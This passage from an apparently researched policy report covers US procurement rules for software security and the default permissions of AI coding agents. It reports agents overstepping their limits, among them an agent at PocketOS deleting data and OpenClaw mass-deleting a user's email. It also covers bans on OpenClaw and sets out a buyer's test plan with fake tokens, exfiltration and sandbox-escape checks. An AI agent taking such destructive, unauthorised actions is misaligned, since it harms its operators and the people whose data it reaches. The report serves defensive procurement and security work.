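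There is little evidence on how well the attestation rule worked. In January 2026, OMB called it "unproven and burdensome" but gave no figures on compliance, cost or security. Writing on behalf of SAFECode, an industry group, Lipner disagreed about the burden in *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*. Lipner wrote that any company with a mature security program would almost certainly meet the requirements, and that SAFECode's main concern was that the form covered only some of NIST's practices.

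If Lipner is right, the form changed little at mature companies, and any benefit came from weaker vendors that improved so they could sign it. A count of signed forms wouldn't show how many improved, since a vendor could sign without changing anything. Comparing flaws in weaker vendors' products before and after 2024 would be more useful, though the rule was fully in effect for less than two years.

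### The withdrawal in January 2026

OMB's director ended the requirement on 23 January with memorandum M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026). It rescinded the 2022 rule and a companion from 2023, but not the executive order behind them. Vought argued that the rule had put paperwork ahead of real investment in security, kept agencies from writing requirements suited to their own needs, and failed to address insecure hardware.

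No single requirement replaced it. Agencies must still keep an inventory of their software and hardware, and each must write security policies that match its own risks. Agencies may keep using the form, and their contracts may require a list of a product's components on request. The administration had already dropped a plan to add the form to the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the main rules for federal purchasing, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026).

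Letting agencies decide has some advantages when they buy AI agents. A research laboratory and a payroll office need different permissions, and an agency can now ask a vendor for a particular setting instead of a general statement. But agencies could already add such terms to their contracts, so the memorandum mainly removed the minimum they had in common.

Separate requirements also weaken the government's influence on the public default. If 20 agencies ask for 20 different configurations, the vendor will build a menu of administrator settings. One shared requirement would make a single restrictive version more attractive to the vendor. SC Media's *The Trump administration's recent OMB memo walks back important secure-by-design concepts* points agencies to CISA's guide for software buyers and its idea of "secure by demand". On this view, suppliers provide just enough security to make the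 sale, so agencies that don't ask for safe defaults shouldn't expect to get them.

### What agencies ask of AI agents

NIST has begun with the more basic problem of how a computer system can tell that an agent is making a request. If an agent uses its owner's password, the system can't give it narrower access than the owner or record its actions separately. In a February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asked companies how they might identify agents and how existing standards would need to change.

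In an August 2026 blog post, NIST wrote that organisations can already issue narrow, short-lived tokens, although the standards need further development. It also warned that moving from fixed API keys to a modern authorization system doesn't automatically fix broad access. Under MCP's scope rule, for example, a client can use OAuth correctly and still request every scope on a server's list. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued NIST's series on agent identity in October.

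NIST (2026) also finalised guidelines in September to help organisations avoid exposing tokens to attackers. PocketOS would have needed slightly different guidance, because its own agent caused the harm and no attacker obtained its token.

Federal agencies may eventually get more specific instructions through NIST's SP 800-53, the catalogue of security controls for federal systems, which already includes least privilege. NIST is writing "overlays" that adapt the catalogue to particular technologies, and plans one for single agents and another for groups of agents. As of 20 October 2026, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* had only an outline for predictive AI and no draft for agents. The title follows an executive order of 29 September that directed agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

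NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), the newest federal advice, deals with agents that break their operators' rules without anyone having instructed or tricked them. The PocketOS deletion fits that description well. But the advice is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate very capable agents, though it may also apply to deployers.

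#### The GSA's draft contract clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges contracts used across the government, has drafted a clause for AI purchases. The first version, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), applied to AI in general. The June version covers only large language models. In *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026), GSA invited comments on the June version until 3 August, before deciding whether to adopt it.

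*GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules for LLM Contractors* (Letson, Fuentes and Delmare, 2026) describes detailed rules on government data, suppliers, foreign control and political neutrality. For example, contractors may not train models on government data, and their systems must prevent staff from viewing it. None of the terms it describes sets what an agent may do by default.

The closest provision would require a contractor to tell the government within seven days of identifying a change that materially weakens a model's safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, and to give 30 days' notice of planned changes to data protection controls. A vendor might have to report an update that gave its agent unrestricted shell access, but it would have no change to report if the agent had that access from the start.

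The draft could still be a useful vehicle for a rule on permissions. It passes duties down to model developers, system operators, integrators and service providers, including companies that have no contract with the government. GSA could use the same route to make each of them responsible for the defaults it controls. It would also have to settle two difficulties:

- The clause exempts a model embedded in a common commercial product, such as a word processor. Letson and colleagues expect disputes over the limits of the exemptions, and a vendor might claim one for an agent inside a code editor.
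- A model may not refuse to produce outputs or conduct analyses because of the contractor's own discretionary policies. Vendors would want confirmation that blocking a dangerous command doesn't count as such a refusal.

### Bans on OpenClaw

Some organisations have responded to agents with broad permissions by restricting or banning them. *AI Freely Controls Computers* (Seo, 2026) reported in February that the South Korean technology companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had restricted OpenClaw. Kakao said it had restricted the agent on its internal network and work devices to protect company information. CloudOne Digital prohibited OpenClaw on all its devices and in every environment it managed. Its *Company-Wide Security Alert* cited the agent's ability to execute commands, read and write files, and install extensions.

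In March, Chinese government agencies and state-owned companies, including the largest banks, warned staff against installing OpenClaw on office devices, according to The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026). Some told employees to report existing installations so that security staff could check and perhaps remove them. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* (2026) reports that some notices only required staff to get approval before installing it. Both articles rely on unnamed sources.

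These bans show that some well-informed organisations would rather do without the agent than accept it as it was, but its default permissions may not have been the only reason. OpenClaw was new, and its malicious skills and many security flaws would have worried a bank even if every command had required approval.

The bans also put little commercial pressure on OpenClaw, because it is free. In April, its maintainers documented that it runs commands without approval by default. All the bans came before that, except perhaps CloudOne Digital's, which is undated. An outright ban gives a maker nothing specific to fix. If a notice had allowed OpenClaw in a sandbox without company credentials, the employer would have been protected and the maintainers would have learned what to offer.

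Free software creates another problem for procurement, because employees can install it without a purchase order. To address this, the Chinese notices covered some personal phones on company networks, and one also applied to the families of military personnel, according to one of The Online Citizen's sources. A company can enforce such rules on its own computers, but it can hardly do so on an employee's laptop at home.

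### Administrator controls and enterprise features

A company that permits agents can instead set their permissions centrally. In Claude Code, administrators can set the starting mode and block the bypass flag for all employees. OpenAI gives Codex administrators similar control over its sandbox and approval settings. This is better than relying on each developer to read the documentation, and it stops people in a hurry from removing restrictions.

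Central control of an agent's settings doesn't reduce the permissions of a broad token that a developer has saved in a file. It may also make the public default less likely to improve, because companies with security teams could demand a safer default but have little reason to once they can lock down their own copies.

Vendors may profit from the difference. Many business software companies offer single sign-on, which lets staff use one company login across applications, only on their more expensive plans. Large companies will pay for it, so including it in the basic plan would lose revenue. A vendor that sold sandbox controls this way would have a reason to keep its basic product less secure.

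There are signs of a similar market for agents. Palazzolo's *Nvidia, Startups Race to Make OpenClaw Safer to Use* describes several companies preparing "enterprise-ready" versions after incidents such as OpenClaw mass-deleting email from the inbox of Summer Yue, an alignment director at Meta. Individuals can use an enterprise version too if it is open source, as NVIDIA's NemoClaw is, but they have to know that they need it.

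Public pressure can sometimes lead a vendor to give all its customers a feature it had charged extra for. In June 2023, the US State Department discovered that hackers were reading its email. It could detect them because it paid for a premium Microsoft licence whose logs recorded access to individual messages. Customers with cheaper licences didn't get those logs. A month later, after pressure from the US government, Microsoft agreed to provide them to standard customers worldwide at no extra charge. The government's importance as a customer probably helped, but so did the embarrassment of the attack, so the case doesn't show that a contract alone could have achieved the same result.

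### A requirement that a buyer can test

A requirement to use "appropriate permissions" would leave the vendor to decide what is appropriate. A buyer could instead put this in a contract for a coding agent:

> As installed, the agent can't use credentials for production systems. Every command runs in a sandbox that blocks network access and changes outside the project folder until a user or administrator allows them. If the sandbox is unavailable, the command fails. The supplier ships the same settings to all new customers at no extra charge.

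The buyer would install the agent on a clean computer, accept every preselected option, and leave any approval prompts unanswered. The buyer would also need a dummy account that resembles a production system, a fake token, and its own server.

| Test | Result that passes |
|---|---|
| Log the computer in to the dummy account, then have the agent run a command that deletes a record there | The record is still there |
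| Put the fake token in the project folder and have the agent send it to the buyer's server | The server receives nothing |
| Have the agent create a file outside the project folder | No file appears |
| Disable the sandbox and try to create the file again | The command fails instead of running on the host |
| Repeat the tests on the version anyone can download | The results are the same |

The tester should first run the same commands without the agent to make sure they work. Otherwise a faulty test server would make every product look safe.

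A cautious model might also refuse to run the commands, which would reveal nothing about the agent's permissions. The buyer can avoid this by replacing the model with a short script that always requests the dangerous action. If the product doesn't allow that, the buyer should treat a refusal by the model as inconclusive, not as a pass.

OpenClaw's default would fail these tests because the sandbox is off. Codex's default would probably pass most of them, though the buyer would have to check what happens when the sandbox is unavailable. Claude Code's default relies on a classifier instead of a sandbox, so it would fail the requirement even if the classifier blocked every command in the table.

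A model's judgment takes much more work to test than a sandbox. This matters even if buyers should care about the result rather than the method, as Anthropic might reasonably argue. If a classifier blocks about 300 independent dangerous commands in a row, the buyer can be 95% confident that it misses fewer than 1% of commands like those. A classifier with the 11% miss rate in Anthropic's experiment would have practically no chance of blocking all 300. A sandbox applies the same rule every time, so a buyer can learn much more from a few attempts of each kind, although they can't rule out every flaw.

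An agent that passes the tests on the first day may not stay restricted. The buyer should repeat the tests after major updates and require notice of any change that widens permissions, as GSA proposes for changes that weaken guardrails. It should also have administrators control who can widen the sandbox, and check how often people widen it. If most developers need an exception in their first week, the limits are too strict for their work.

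A vendor is most likely to resist the last sentence of the requirement, because it prevents the vendor from giving the safe version only to the buyer. In the example with 100,000 users, the vendor would want at least $800,000 a year to accept that sentence. If 5% of users left, the net social gain would be $60 for each of the remaining 95,000, or $5.7 million. A private buyer would get very little of that gain and would probably drop the sentence during negotiations. A government has a better reason to pay for it, since it is also responsible for the people whose data those users' agents can reach.
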